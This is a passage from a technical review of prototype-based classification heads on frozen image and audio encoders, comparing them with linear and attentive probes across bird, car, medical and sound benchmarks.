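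A shared scale can still affect training. In *Infinite Mixture Prototypes for Few-Shot Learning*, Allen, Shelhamer and colleagues (2019) added a shared, learned width to a network with one prototype per class. Accuracy rose from 66.1% to 67.2% on mini-ImageNet, a small collection of everyday photographs, and stayed at 65.2% on a task of recognizing alphabets. The width didn't change the shape of the boundaries, so the gain on mini-ImageNet probably came from its effect on the encoder's training, which doesn't happen when the encoder is frozen.

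A linear adapter followed by one prototype per class is still a linear probe, by the same algebra as before. A nonlinear adapter can separate classes that a linear probe cannot. For example, if it replaces each of the four points with the product of its coordinates, both A points become 1 and both B points become −1. One simple prototype per class is then enough, because the adapter has already separated the classes.

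### Why the number of prototypes is a capacity setting

If every training example is a prototype, the winner-takes-all head becomes a nearest-neighbor classifier. Each training vector is at distance zero from its own prototype, so the head reproduces all the training labels, even random ones, unless two inputs with different labels have the same vector. In this case, perfect training accuracy is not evidence that the representation separates the classes.

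The number of prototypes, which can range from one per class to one per example, determines how complicated the boundary can be. A standard measure of this is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that can be arranged so that the classifier can split them into two classes in every possible way. For a linear classifier in d dimensions, it is d + 1, which is three in the plane. Gunn and Kuncheva (2019) showed in *Bounds for the VC Dimension of 1NN Prototype Sets* that using three prototypes in the plane raises it to six. They also corrected an earlier claim, cited more than 50 times, that the VC dimension equals the number of prototypes.

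For m prototypes in total, with m at least 3, in d dimensions, Gunn and Kuncheva give a lower bound of dm + 2 − d on the VC dimension. Anthony proved an upper bound of 2dm log₂(16em²), where e is about 2.718, and showed that the VC dimension grows in proportion to dm log m when d is at least 4. With 1,024 dimensions and 20 prototypes for each of two classes, the VC dimension is between 39,938 and about 1.3 million, compared with 1,025 for a linear probe. These bounds apply to a winner-takes-all head with freely placed prototypes and one vector per input. They describe what the head could fit, but training may not find such a solution.

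A linear probe can memorize too when examples are scarce. Ten examples for each of 21 classes make 210 vectors. If these are linearly independent, as 210 vectors in 1,024 dimensions usually are, a linear probe can fit any labels for them.

Extra capacity helps most when a class consists of several separate groups. In the alphabet task, where each class contains many different characters, Allen and colleagues raised accuracy from 65.2% to 92.0% by letting the data determine the number of clusters per class. On mini-ImageNet, the same change added only 0.9 points to the 67.2% reached with a learned width. Their encoder was trained with the clusters, so these figures don't show how much a frozen encoder would gain.

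Rauch and colleagues tested a frozen encoder on recordings of 21 bird species from the High Sierra Nevada. Their prototype head reached a mAP of 39.2% with five prototypes per class, 49.9% with 20 and 50.0% with 30. When they also fine-tuned the encoder, the score rose only from 52.2% with five prototypes to 54.9% with 20. A likely reason is that fine-tuning can move the embeddings of a species' calls closer to a few prototypes, while a frozen encoder can't, so the head needs more prototypes to cover them.

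Every run used the same frozen encoder, so the difference of almost 11 points came entirely from the head. Comparisons between encoders are hard to interpret if their heads have different numbers of prototypes, so *Unmute the Patch Tokens* uses 20 per class for every encoder, except on one large dataset, where it uses 10.

### Comparing the number of parameters

Rauch and colleagues also compare the sizes of three probes. Here C is the number of classes, D is the length of a token (1,024 in the table), and J is the number of prototypes per class (20 in the table). The Sierra Nevada task has 21 classes, and their Amazon Basin task has 132 species.

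| Probe | Trainable parameters | 21 classes | 132 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | C(D + 1) | 21,525 | 135,300 |
| Prototype | C[J(D + 1) + 1] | 430,521 | 2,706,132 |
| Attentive | 2D² + (C + 1)D + C | 2,119,701 | 2,233,476 |

With 21 classes, the prototype head has 20 times as many parameters as the linear probe and about a fifth as many as the attentive probe. The encoder has 307 million parameters. Each new class adds 20,501 parameters to the prototype head but only 1,025 to the attentive probe, so the prototype head is larger than the attentive probe from 108 classes onward.

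The attentive probe in the table is also larger than necessary. An attentive probe compares each patch token with one or more learned vectors, called queries, and uses the results as weights for averaging the tokens. A linear classifier then reads the average. Most of the 2.1 million parameters belong to two D × D matrices that transform the tokens, one before the comparison and one before the averaging. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) shows that the comparison matrix is redundant, since the queries can absorb it. Removing it reduces the total to about 1.1 million parameters with 32 queries and 21 classes. The paper's smallest version drops both matrices and keeps a single query. It has only 1,024 more parameters than a linear probe, but the single query limits its performance.

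A query in an attentive probe is similar to a prototype, since both are compared with every patch token. In a prototype head, the strength of the best match is the evidence for a class. An attentive probe uses match strength only to weight the tokens, then classifies their weighted average. A user can therefore trace a prototype head's score to particular matches more directly than an attentive probe's.

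A head's parameter count does not reliably indicate its flexibility. If each input is a single vector, a head that sums cosines would have the same 430,521 parameters, but its 20 prototypes per class would add up to one weight vector.

### When class means and linear weights align

A linear probe and a head with class means as prototypes usually differ, even though both are linear. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) restates an older result that explains the difference. If the features are fixed and training minimizes squared error, the best weights are found by subtracting the average over all classes from each class mean, then multiplying by the inverse of the features' covariance matrix. The inverse reduces the influence of directions in which the features vary a lot. Suppose that two equally common classes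 have means (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and that within each class the coordinates vary independently, with variance 1 in the first and 9 in the second. The class-mean head weights both coordinates equally, while the best linear probe gives the first nine times as much weight as the second.

Papyan and colleagues found that this difference tends to disappear when the encoder itself trains on the classes for long enough. They trained three types of convolutional network on seven image datasets, with equal numbers of examples per class, and continued well after the training error had reached roughly zero. Four changes then occurred together, which they named neural collapse:

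- The final vectors of all training images in a class converged to the class mean.
- The centered class means approached equal lengths and equal angles, with a cosine of −1/(C − 1) between any two.
- The weights of the final linear classifier became proportional to the centered class means.
- The classifier's decisions approached those of the nearest-class-mean rule.

The algebra from the start of this section shows why the last two changes occur together. After centering, a class-mean head has weights proportional to the centered means and offsets equal to minus their squared lengths. Once those lengths are equal, the offsets are equal and no longer affect the decision. For an encoder trained to this point on the same classes, replacing its linear classifier with class-mean prototypes should therefore change few predictions. Additional prototypes would add little, because all the training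 images of a class have almost the same vector. For example, 20 exemplars for a sparrow class might be visibly different photographs with nearly identical final vectors.

Most encoders in this field don't meet these conditions. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), a study of neural collapse in language models, lists consistent labels and training past zero error among the requirements. DINOv3 and the bird-sound encoder of Rauch and colleagues learned without class labels, so there is no particular reason to expect their class means to match the weights of a linear probe. Papyan and colleagues measured only the final vector for the whole image. Even in a fully collapsed network, the patch tokens for a sparrow's head and wing can differ, and a classification head that compares prototypes with patches could use that difference.

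## How are prototypes built on frozen features, and how accurate are the resulting classifiers?

A prototype head works on a frozen encoder only if its prototypes lie close to vectors that the head receives. Researchers achieve this by choosing or clustering training data, by learning prototypes from the labels, or by first training extra layers that rearrange the encoder's tokens. The amount of training between the encoder and the prototypes strongly affects both accuracy and what the prototypes describe.

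### Prototypes taken from the training data

IDEAL, the winner-takes-all design by Angelov, Kangin and Zhang, requires the least training. The frozen encoder turns each training image into one vector, and the method clusters these vectors to pick representative training images as prototypes. Because the prototypes are already training images, the head needs no projection.

Vasilakakis and Iakovidis apply a similar idea to patches. Their encoder, a small vision transformer, outputs 196 patch tokens of 384 numbers each. They cluster the tokens of each class, normal or abnormal tissue, into 5 to 15 groups and use the group centers as prototypes. They call the clustering k-medoids, in which each center is a real patch token, when describing the method, but k-means, in which each center is an average, when describing the experiments. In either case, users see the real training patch nearest to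 the prototype.

The similarity between a patch token f and a prototype p depends on p's share of f's total distance to all prototypes:

s(f, p) = 1 − ‖f − p‖ / Σⱼ ‖f − pⱼ‖

If a patch is at distances 1 and 3 from two prototypes, its similarities to them are 0.75 and 0.25. The method rescales these values and describes them with terms such as Low, Medium and High. A value can partly fit two terms, which is why the rules are called fuzzy. For each class, the method multiplies each similarity by how well its best term fits, then averages the results over the class's prototypes. It assigns the patch to the class with the higher average, and classifies an image as abnormal if at least half of its patches are abnormal. On KID, a set of images from swallowed capsule cameras, the procedure can be written as 35 if-then rules with at most six conditions each.

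The linear probe in this study uses the same tokens, also classifies each patch, and takes the same vote, so the comparison isolates the effect of prototypes better than most. The table gives results for the last layer of two encoders, one pretrained on endoscopy images and one on everyday photographs. For KID and Kvasir-v2, the score is the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random abnormal image above a random normal one. For Kvasir-SEG, it is the Dice score, which measures how well the predicted and true polyp regions overlap. A perfect score is 1 on both measures.

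| Task | Pretraining | Fuzzy rules | Nearest prototypes | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KID | Endoscopy | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| KID | Photographs | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Kvasir-v2 | Endoscopy | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Kvasir-v2 | Photographs | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Kvasir-SEG | Endoscopy | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Kvasir-SEG | Photographs | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

The fuzzy rules come close to the linear probe but never beat it. On KID, the linear probe does equally well with both encoders, while the rules score three points lower with the encoder pretrained on photographs. That encoder probably holds about as much usable information for the task, but its tokens don't group as neatly around a few centers. In a separate sweep on KID, increasing the number of prototypes per class from five to fifteen raised the rules' AUC from 0.78 to 0.85.

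Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, also cluster patch tokens, but they want each prototype of a class to cover a different body part. Their encoder is DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. The first stage has these steps:

1. Remove the background patches from each training image.
2. Assign each remaining patch to one of its class's three or five prototypes. The assignment maximizes total similarity, on the condition that each prototype gets about the same number of patches.
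3. Move each prototype a small step toward the average of its patches, and repeat with the next batch of images.

The equal shares in the second step prevent one prototype from covering most of the bird. Without the constraints on the assignment, accuracy on the CUB-200-2011 bird photographs was only 9.3%. Each prototype is an average over many patches, so it isn't a real training patch, although the nearest training patch can illustrate it. The head classifies an image by max pooling, as ProtoPNet does, and then taking a weighted average of the results for each class.

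With five prototypes per species, this head reached 78.0% accuracy on the birds. A linear classifier on the summary token of an encoder of the same size (DINOv2-B, 86 million weights) reached 89.6%. In a second stage, Zhu and colleagues freeze the prototypes and insert a new transformer block after the encoder's last one. The new block starts as a copy of the one before it, with two of its layers set to zero so that it initially changes nothing. They then train this block and the prototypes' weights in the class score, using the classification error and a loss that pulls each patch toward its assigned prototype. This raises accuracy to 91.0%.

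The original encoder weights never change, but the new block is a large adapter. A standard block of this size has about 12 × 768² = 7.1 million weights, roughly nine times the number of values in the 1,000 prototypes.

### Class prototypes for components of an image

*ComFe* (Mannix, Hodgkinson and Bondell, 2024) first reduces each image to five vectors, using a transformer decoder, a small network that reads all the patch tokens. On bird photographs, one of the five regularly covers the head, another the wings and tail, and two the background. Mannix and colleagues call these vectors "image prototypes," but "components" fits better here because the decoder computes them anew for every image. *ComFe* then compares the components with fixed reference vectors called "class prototypes," three for each class and an equal number for background.

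The head uses cosine similarity twice, first between patches and components, then between components and class prototypes. A softmax turns each set of similarities into probabilities, and the head combines them:

P(class | patch) = Σⱼ P(class | component j) × P(component j | patch)

Suppose a patch belongs 90% to a component over a sparrow's crown and 10% to one over the grass. If the crown component gives an 80% probability for clay-colored sparrow and the grass component gives 10%, the patch's probability for that species is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73%. The image's score for the species is the highest probability among its patches.

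Training adjusts the decoder and the class prototypes while the encoder stays frozen. The decoder has 8, 32 or 57 million parameters, depending on the encoder's size. The class prototypes are free vectors, and a user sees the training-image component nearest to each. For most bird species, the trained head uses only one of the three prototypes, and the others drift into regions far from any training data. Reducing this to one prototype per class lowers accuracy only from 77.6% to 76.7% on aircraft and leaves it at 91.0% on cars. Much of the class separation must therefore happen in the encoder and the decoder.

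Mannix and colleagues compared ComFe with published results for linear classifiers on three sizes of DINOv2 and nine datasets. At every size, ComFe scored higher on six datasets, including the 1,000-class ImageNet (86.7% against 86.3% with the large encoder), and 0.3 to 1.3 points lower on the other three, which cover birds, pets and flowers. The linear classifier uses only the summary token, while ComFe processes all patch tokens with millions of trained weights, so its higher scores are not evidence that prototypes themselves improve accuracy.

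### Shared prototypes behind an adapter

Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2024), in *ProtoS-ViT*, aim for as few prototypes as possible. They start with 300, which all classes share, and let training remove most of them. The computation has five steps:

1. A frozen DINOv2 encoder produces the patch tokens.
2. An adapter of three small layers transforms each token separately into a vector of 512 numbers.
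3. The head computes the cosine between each transformed token and each prototype, and a softmax across prototypes makes them compete for the patch.
4. For each prototype, a small filter looks at the similarity map, both at single patches and at 3 × 3 neighborhoods, and the head keeps the maximum.
5. A linear layer with non-negative weights turns the prototype scores into class scores.

Everything after the first step is trained. A sparsity penalty on the prototypes' contributions to the class scores removes prototypes. Its main term divides the square of the contributions' sum by the sum of their squares. If one prototype contributes 3 and two contribute nothing, the ratio is 9/9 = 1, and if all three contribute 1, it is 9/3 = 3. The ratio roughly counts the prototypes in use, regardless of the size of the scores, and training pushes it down. A second loss prevents the prototypes from all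 disappearing early in training.

On the bird dataset, 39 prototypes remained, and a typical prediction uses about six of them. Because there are far fewer prototypes than species, the head must identify most species by combinations of prototypes. Accuracy was 85.2%, compared with 90.5% for a linear classifier on DINOv2-L. ProtoS-ViT also uses the large version of the encoder, with about 300 million weights, so encoder size does not explain the gap. The encoders differ only in that Turbé and colleagues use a variant with register tokens, while the linear result comes from the original DINOv2 publication.

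The small number of prototypes explains only part of the gap. With a different setting of the sparsity penalty, the head kept 113 prototypes and reached 86.7% accuracy, still almost four percentage points below the linear classifier.

*Tell me why* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2025) presents the successor, ProtoFM. ProtoFM keeps the frozen encoder, the adapter, the 300 initial prototypes and the non-negative weights, but replaces the filter and maximum with an average over each prototype's few strongest matches. Training also uses two altered versions of each image and rewards the head for assigning the same patch to the same prototype in both. With the smaller DINOv2-B encoder and 1.3 million trained parameters, ProtoFM reached 86.3% on the birds with 74 prototypes. On chest X-rays, with an encoder pretrained on such images, its AUC for detecting pneumonia was 0.861, against 0.884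 for a linear probe.

Neither design projects its prototypes onto training patches. In *Tell me why*, Turbé and colleagues defend this choice with theories of human concept learning, in which people either store many examples of a concept or form an abstraction. They argue that tying a concept to one patch matches neither theory. That may be a good reason to prefer unprojected prototypes as concepts, but without projection, the patches shown to the user are only near neighbors of the prototype.

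PIP-Net, the 2023 design that first aimed at very short explanations, uses each output channel of its network as a prototype, without separate prototype vectors. A softmax across channels determines which prototype a patch belongs to. The original version, which used a fine-tuned convolutional encoder, scored 84.3% on the bird dataset with 495 prototypes. As Mannix and colleagues point out, a frozen encoder's channels cannot learn to become prototypes, so PIP-Net then needs an additional trained layer on top.

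### Prototypes pretrained without labels

All the methods so far build prototypes for one task. *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) learns a reusable set of prototypes before anyone has chosen the labels. Song, Sethi and colleagues tested it on heart recordings (electrocardiograms, or ECGs) and sound, not on photographs, but the construction does not depend on the type of input.

Pretraining trains the encoder and prototypes together on unlabeled data. For each input, the model computes a similarity score with every prototype. It learns to produce similar scores for two recordings from the same patient, or two segments of the same sound clip, and different scores for unrelated inputs. Another loss keeps the prototypes apart.

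For a labeled task, an assignment algorithm gives each label a fixed number of prototypes from the set, without any gradient training. Projection then replaces each assigned prototype with a training example of that label, or a segment of one. Finally, a classifier learns to combine an input's similarities to these prototypes. The encoder can stay frozen during this phase, or researchers can fine-tune it before projection.

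On the ECG tasks, ProtoSSL outperformed prototype models pretrained with labels when labeled data were scarce, down to 256 examples. With fine-tuning, it also outperformed them on the full datasets. Song and colleagues also applied the clustering method of Zhu and colleagues to a pretrained ECG encoder. It performed poorly and failed to converge on small datasets, partly because it needs each class to have many more patches than prototypes.

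ProtoSSL is less suitable as a probe of an existing encoder. Its encoder is frozen only after learning to express inputs through these particular prototypes, so good results show that this joint pretraining works, but they are little evidence of what an encoder trained for other purposes would contain.

### Birds, cars and the linear probe

Researchers tested four of the designs on the same bird photographs and on Stanford Cars, which has photographs of 196 car models. The table compares their results with published results for linear classifiers on the same size of DINOv2. The prototype counts are for the bird dataset, and ComFe's count excludes background prototypes. The table includes only the bird results from Zhu and colleagues because their car results are in a separate supplement.

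| Head | Encoder | Adapter | Prototypes | Birds (linear) | Cars (linear) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, first stage | Base | None | 1,000 | 78.0% (89.6%) | – |
| Zhu and colleagues, both stages | Base | Transformer block | 1,000 | 91.0% (89.6%) | – |
| ComFe | Base | Decoder | 600 | 88.3% (89.6%) | 92.6% (88.2%) |
| ComFe | Large | Decoder | 600 | 89.2% (90.5%) | 93.6% (90.1%) |
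| ProtoFM | Base | Small layers | 74 | 86.3% (89.6%) | 92.4% (88.2%) |
| ProtoS-ViT | Large | Small layers | 39 | 85.2% (90.5%) | 93.5% (90.1%) |

ComFe, ProtoFM and ProtoS-ViT all beat the linear classifier by three to four points on cars, but none does so on birds. All three designs show this pattern, so it isn't a quirk of any one of them. This is likely because DINOv2's summary token captures birds better than car models, which leaves more for a head to gain from the patch tokens on cars. Consistent with this, ComFe's advantage on cars shrinks as the encoder grows, from 9.5 points with the small encoder to 4.4 with the base size and 3.5 with the large one.

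The choice of encoder also matters more than the differences between similar heads. When Turbé and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with OpenCLIP, an encoder trained on images with captions, ProtoS-ViT's accuracy fell from 85.2% to 79.1% on birds but rose from 93.5% to 93.8% on cars. The encoders ranked the same way with a simple classifier, which did better with OpenCLIP only on cars among the three datasets tested.

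To compare prototype designs, Zhu and colleagues trained ProtoPNet and four of its successors on the same DINOv2-B encoder, with three added transformer blocks instead of one. Accuracy on the birds ranged from 87.0% to 90.8% across these five designs and their own, with three or five prototypes per class. Removing the added block from their own design lowered accuracy by 13 points, more than three times that range. How the prototypes are built seems to matter little for accuracy once the encoder has a trainable block on top.

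### Prototype heads on DINOv3

Huang, McKay and Durr (2026) give the broadest comparison on a recent encoder in *DDxBasis*. They retrained published methods with the base-size DINOv3 on five medical tasks: skin lesions, stained blood cells, unstained white blood cells, bone marrow cells and chest X-rays. Scores for the X-rays are AUC in percent. The other scores are balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy of each class so that rare classes count equally. The attentive probe is useful here because it reads the patch tokens, as the prototype heads do.

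| Method | Skin | Blood | Unstained | Marrow | Chest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, frozen | 71.1 | 96.6 | 62.5 | 59.4 | 75.2 |
| Attentive probe, frozen | 76.4 | 98.3 | 68.5 | 70.1 | 79.2 |
| Zhu and colleagues, frozen | 73.8 | 97.9 | 67.7 | 71.4 | 61.0 |
| PIP-Net, frozen | 69.6 | 97.9 | 68.9 | 66.5 | 75.2 |
| ProtoViT, fine-tuned | 76.6 | 99.3 | 77.7 | 76.2 | 78.0 |
| MCPNet, fine-tuned | 70.2 | 98.9 | 74.8 | 73.2 | 61.4 |
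| DDxBasis, frozen | 86.1 | 99.4 | 78.6 | 80.6 | 81.3 |

The two frozen prototype heads beat the linear probe in seven of ten results and tie in one. They lose to the attentive probe in eight of ten, so most of their advantage over the linear probe probably comes from access to the patch tokens. On bone marrow, for example, the attentive probe beats the linear probe by 10.7 points, and the two prototype heads beat it by 12.0 and 7.1.

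ProtoViT, a prototype network designed for vision transformers, and MCPNet, which uses prototypes at several layers, appear only with fine-tuned encoders. Huang and colleagues trained a method end to end if its frozen version scored below the linear probe, but the table of results does not show how far below it these two scored. MCPNet's fine-tuned results also come from a ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, so they do not show how well the method works with DINOv3.

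A prototype head designed for joint training can still work on a frozen encoder. PIP-Net was designed to train its encoder too, and it works reasonably well here. In joint training, the patch tokens move toward the prototypes, and freezing the encoder prevents this. PIP-Net's extra trained layer may compensate, because it can sort the tokens in a way the frozen encoder no longer can. The method of Zhu and colleagues avoids the problem by placing its prototypes in the middle of existing tokens. If so, a head can work on a frozen encoder when its prototypes start from the existing tokens or when an adapter can bring the tokens to the prototypes. Huang and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

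The groups are also less distinct than one would expect from their labels. PIP-Net and the method of Zhu and colleagues both count as frozen methods, but PIP-Net scores below the linear probe on skin images, and Zhu and colleagues' method scores 14 points below it on chest X-rays. A plausible cause of the X-ray result is that one X-ray can show several diseases, so a method that clusters the patches of each class separately will put the same patches into several classes' clusters.

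DDxBasis, in the last row of the table, also keeps DINOv3 frozen but reads all 12 of its layers. In each layer, 12 learned units compete for the patches and divide the image into regions. For each region, the model computes the average token and, to capture texture, how the tokens vary together. A gate then estimates whether the unit's pattern is present, and the class score is a sum of these estimates with non-negative weights. DDxBasis is not a prototype head, because it does not compare tokens with prototypes, but it beats the fine-tuned ProtoViT on all five tasks without changing the encoder. The frozen representation therefore contains the information needed for higher scores, and the frozen prototype heads score lower because they do not use all of it.

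The choice of layer is one of those limits. Existing prototype heads mostly use the last layer, but DDxBasis's most accurate single layers were the sixth to ninth. A single-layer version scored 80.0 on skin, and summing all twelve layers raised this to 86.1.

### The adapter problem

An adapter usually raises accuracy, but the head then compares prototypes with the adapter's output instead of the encoder's features. Claims about the encoder's concepts therefore hold only to the extent that the adapter preserves the similarities between those features.

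Even a very simple adapter can greatly change the similarities between a frozen encoder's tokens. Suppose the encoder gives the clay-colored sparrow the token (1, 0.1) and the Brewer's sparrow (1, −0.1). Their cosine similarity is 0.98, so they are almost the same by that measure. An adapter that multiplies the first coordinate by 0.1 turns the tokens into (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1), whose cosine similarity is 0. The head can now have a clearly different prototype for each species. As with joint training, a user who sees only these prototypes can't tell that the encoder's tokens for the two species were almost the same.

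With a linear adapter, researchers can at least trace a prototype back. If the adapter multiplies each token z by a matrix W, then the dot product of the result with a prototype p is

(Wz) · p = z · (Wᵀp)

When the adapter is a linear map W, a prototype p corresponds to the direction Wᵀp in the encoder's space. If the adapter is nonlinear, the prototype generally has no single corresponding direction, because it can respond to tokens from several unrelated regions.

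Adapters also differ in how much context they can add. The one in ProtoS-ViT processes each patch separately, so identical tokens stay identical. The transformer block of Zhu and colleagues and the decoder in ComFe use attention, which mixes information from the whole image. Identical tokens can therefore leave the transformer block as different vectors if the rest of the image differs. Because adapters with attention can combine information from different patches in new ways, the prototypes partly describe what the adapter has computed.

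Ignoring this would make the results of Zhu and colleagues misleading. Their head reaches 78.0% without the trained block and 91.0% with it, and the block is the main difference, since the encoder and prototypes are the same. The 78.0% reflects how well the encoder's own tokens cluster into useful parts, while the 91.0% reflects the encoder and block together. Neither figure alone measures the information in the encoder. A linear classifier reaches 89.6% without any adapter, so the encoder's features already largely contained the species differences, but in a form that similarity to a few cluster centers did not capture.

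Some designs include training losses that are meant to keep the adapter close to the encoder. ComFe's training rewards components that lie near the frozen patch tokens. ProtoFM has an alignment loss that encourages patches with similar frozen tokens to have similar prototype assignments. In *Tell me why*, Turbé and colleagues removed this loss and tested the model on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds with exactly known body parts. Accuracy barely changed (95.8% to 96.0%), but a score for how consistently each prototype marks the same body part fell from 0.65 to 0.37. When Zhu and colleagues trained their block without the loss that ties patches to prototypes, accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, but consistency fell from 66% to 56%.

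Accuracy therefore can't show whether an adapter has preserved the encoder's structure. Zhu and colleagues report results for the same head with and without its adapter, which shows how much the head depends on it. Researchers could also train one linear classifier on the adapter's output and another on the frozen tokens, with the same pooling for both. If the first is much more accurate, the adapter has made the classes easier to separate, and that improvement should not be attributed to the prototypes. More directly, researchers could compare which patches are most similar to each other before and after the adapter. If a prototype's nearest patches were also close together in the frozen representation, the prototype describes a group that the encoder had already formed.

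## Do prototype heads measure the quality of a representation better than other probes?

Without an adapter, a prototype head's score can measure the quality of the frozen encoder's tokens. Two studies, both on sound, use prototype heads this way. In both, prototypes usually score far higher than linear probes and somewhat higher than attentive probes. But a higher score isn't necessarily a better measurement, and most of the gain over linear probes comes from using the patch tokens, which attentive probes also do.

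### Four probes on bird sounds

Rauch and colleagues pretrained Bird-MAE, a masked autoencoder for bird sounds, to reconstruct the rest of each spectrogram from a quarter of its patches. They then froze the encoder and trained four probes on the 21 species of the High Sierra Nevada task. The linear probe and a small network with one hidden layer take the average of the patch tokens as input, while the attentive probe and the prototype head take the tokens separately. The table gives the mAP in percent, with Audio-MAE, a masked autoencoder pretrained on general sounds, in the last row.

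| Encoder | Linear | Small network | Attentive | Prototypes | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird-MAE, Base | 13.1 | 17.2 | 43.1 | 43.8 | 52.1 |
| Bird-MAE, Large | 13.3 | 15.2 | 47.8 | 50.0 | 55.3 |
| Bird-MAE, Huge | 13.8 | 18.7 | 45.7 | 47.5 | 54.1 |
| Audio-MAE, Base | 9.4 | 10.5 | 31.4 | 20.9 | 43.1 |

With the large Bird-MAE, prototypes score almost 37 points higher than the linear probe but only about two points higher than the attentive probe. Their average score across the study's eight bird tasks comes within about three points of fine-tuning.

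The prototype head's lead over the attentive probe depends on the number of prototypes, which Rauch and colleagues chose on this same task. With 15 per species instead of 20, the head scored 47.5%, just below the attentive probe. The lead is much larger when labels are scarce. With ten recordings per species, the prototype head scored 38.7% and the attentive probe 31.6%. On the Amazon Basin task, with a single recording for each of 132 species, the scores were 14.4% and 3.2%. The prototype head has more parameters than the attentive probe on that task, so a smaller size can't explain its higher score.

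Two encoders go against the pattern. One of them, Audio-MAE, scored more than ten points lower with prototypes than with the attentive probe. Rauch and colleagues suggest that prototypes may benefit from pretraining on the right kind of sound. *Unmute the Patch Tokens* casts doubt on this explanation. It tests Audio-MAE on the same birds, with a prototype head of the same design and at most 64 clips per species, and prototypes beat the attentive probe by 34.6% to 28.3%. The studies used different training clips, and the later one searched for a good learning rate for every combination of encoder, task and probe. The low score in the table may therefore reflect how the head was trained more than what Audio-MAE represents. Audio-MAE's prototype scores differ by almost 14 points between the two studies, which is also a reason to be cautious about comparing probe scores across papers.

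The other exception is an encoder trained with SimCLR, a contrastive method that teaches the encoder to give two altered versions of one recording similar vectors, and different recordings different vectors. Prototypes scored below the linear probe on six of the eight tasks, averaging 11.8% against the probe's 12.8%. Rauch and colleagues suspect that the training objective is the cause. This is plausible because SimCLR trains a vector for the whole recording and doesn't directly train individual patches to be informative. But this encoder also has a different architecture and only 20 million weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

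### Binarized prototypes

*Unmute the Patch Tokens* introduces a version of the head whose prototypes contain only the values 1 and −1. The head stores an ordinary vector p̃ for each prototype and uses only the signs of its coordinates:

p = sign(p̃)

A stored vector (0.3, −1.2, 0.05) gives the prototype (1, −1, 1). As before, the head compares this prototype with every patch token by cosine similarity and keeps the highest similarity.

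Gradient training calculates how the error would respond to a tiny change in each of the numbers stored for such a prototype. A tiny change almost never alters a sign, so the calculated response would be zero. The head therefore uses a "straight-through estimator", which computes the scores with the signs but updates the stored numbers as if the sign function had a slope of 1. If several updates move the last coordinate from 0.05 to −0.02, the prototype changes to (1, −1, −1). After training, the head needs to keep only the signs, so a prototype with 768 coordinates takes up 96 bytes instead of 3,072, which is useful for small recording devices in the field.

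Unlike the earlier design, the new head also shares its prototypes across all classes and has no diversity loss. The paper argues that binary prototypes become nearly orthogonal without this loss. Two random binary vectors of this length typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in magnitude, but so do two random real-valued vectors. The high dimension may therefore explain the near-orthogonality better than binarization does.

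An ablation separates these changes by adding a head with shared prototypes that are not binarized. With the number of prototypes used in the main experiments, binarization changed the score by less than one point on two multi-label datasets and lowered it by up to 2.3 points on a single-label dataset. With only one prototype per class, it lowered the single-label score by up to 14 points. Sharing prototypes between classes raised Audio-MAE's score by one to two points on the multi-label datasets and made little difference for the other four encoders. The paper's claim that the shared design is consistently and significantly better is stronger than these results support.

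### Six audio encoders

The main experiment in *Unmute the Patch Tokens* compares six Base-size encoders, each with about 86 million weights. All learned from masked spectrograms without labels, mostly on AudioSet, a large collection of sounds from YouTube videos. Audio-MAE and Dasheng reconstruct the spectrogram, while BEATs predicts codes that stand for sounds. EAT, SSLAM and ASiT learn at least partly by matching the output of a slowly updated copy of the network.

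The 14 datasets consist of five general multi-label tasks, seven bird tasks with at most 64 clips per species, and two tasks with one label per clip. The researchers stored each encoder's final-layer tokens for every clip and trained all the probes on them. The next table shows seven of the eleven probes, with scores averaged over the six encoders and the five general tasks. The sizes are for URBAN-SED, which has ten classes of city sounds.

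| Probe | What it reads | Parameters | Average mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Summary token | 8,000 | 53.1 |
| Small network | Summary token | 398,000 | 55.6 |
| Linear | All patch tokens, joined | 3.9 million | 51.2 |
| Convolution | Patch tokens | 2.7 million | 61.4 |
| Attentive | Patch tokens | 1.2 million | 64.2 |
| Prototypes, one class each | Patch tokens | 155,000 | 67.0 |
| Prototypes, binarized and shared | Patch tokens | 155,000 | 67.5 |

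Binarized prototypes beat the usual linear probe by 14.4 points on these tasks and by 12.2 points on the bird tasks. The choice of probe also changes which encoders look good:

| Encoder | Linear | Attentive | Binarized prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEATs | 61.2 | 65.5 | 70.7 |
| ASiT | 55.4 | 59.2 | 61.3 |
| EAT | 54.7 | 66.7 | 70.2 |
| SSLAM | 53.9 | 66.3 | 70.3 |
| Dasheng | 52.8 | 66.1 | 68.2 |
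| Audio-MAE | 40.6 | 61.5 | 64.5 |

BEATs ranks first with both the linear probe and prototypes, so the paper overstates the change when it describes the ranking as completely reshuffled. SSLAM rises from fourth to second with prototypes, but it leads EAT by only 0.1 points. ASiT falls from second to last, but it is also last with the attentive probe, so its fall doesn't depend on prototypes. Its summary token is relatively good, and its patch tokens add less than those of the other encoders.

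### Patch tokens, capacity or prototypes?

The attentive probe, which has no prototypes, scores 11.1 points higher than the linear probe on the general tasks, about three quarters of the 14.4-point gain. Prototypes could have added at most the remaining 3.3 points on average.

Adding parameters alone improves a probe only slightly. A hidden layer on top of the summary token multiplies the number of parameters by about 50 on URBAN-SED but adds only 2.5 points on average. A linear probe on all the patch tokens, joined into one long vector, uses the same tokens as the prototype head and has about 25 times as many parameters, yet it scores lower than the linear probe on the summary token. It helps more to pick out the relevant patches wherever they occur, which joining the tokens doesn't do.

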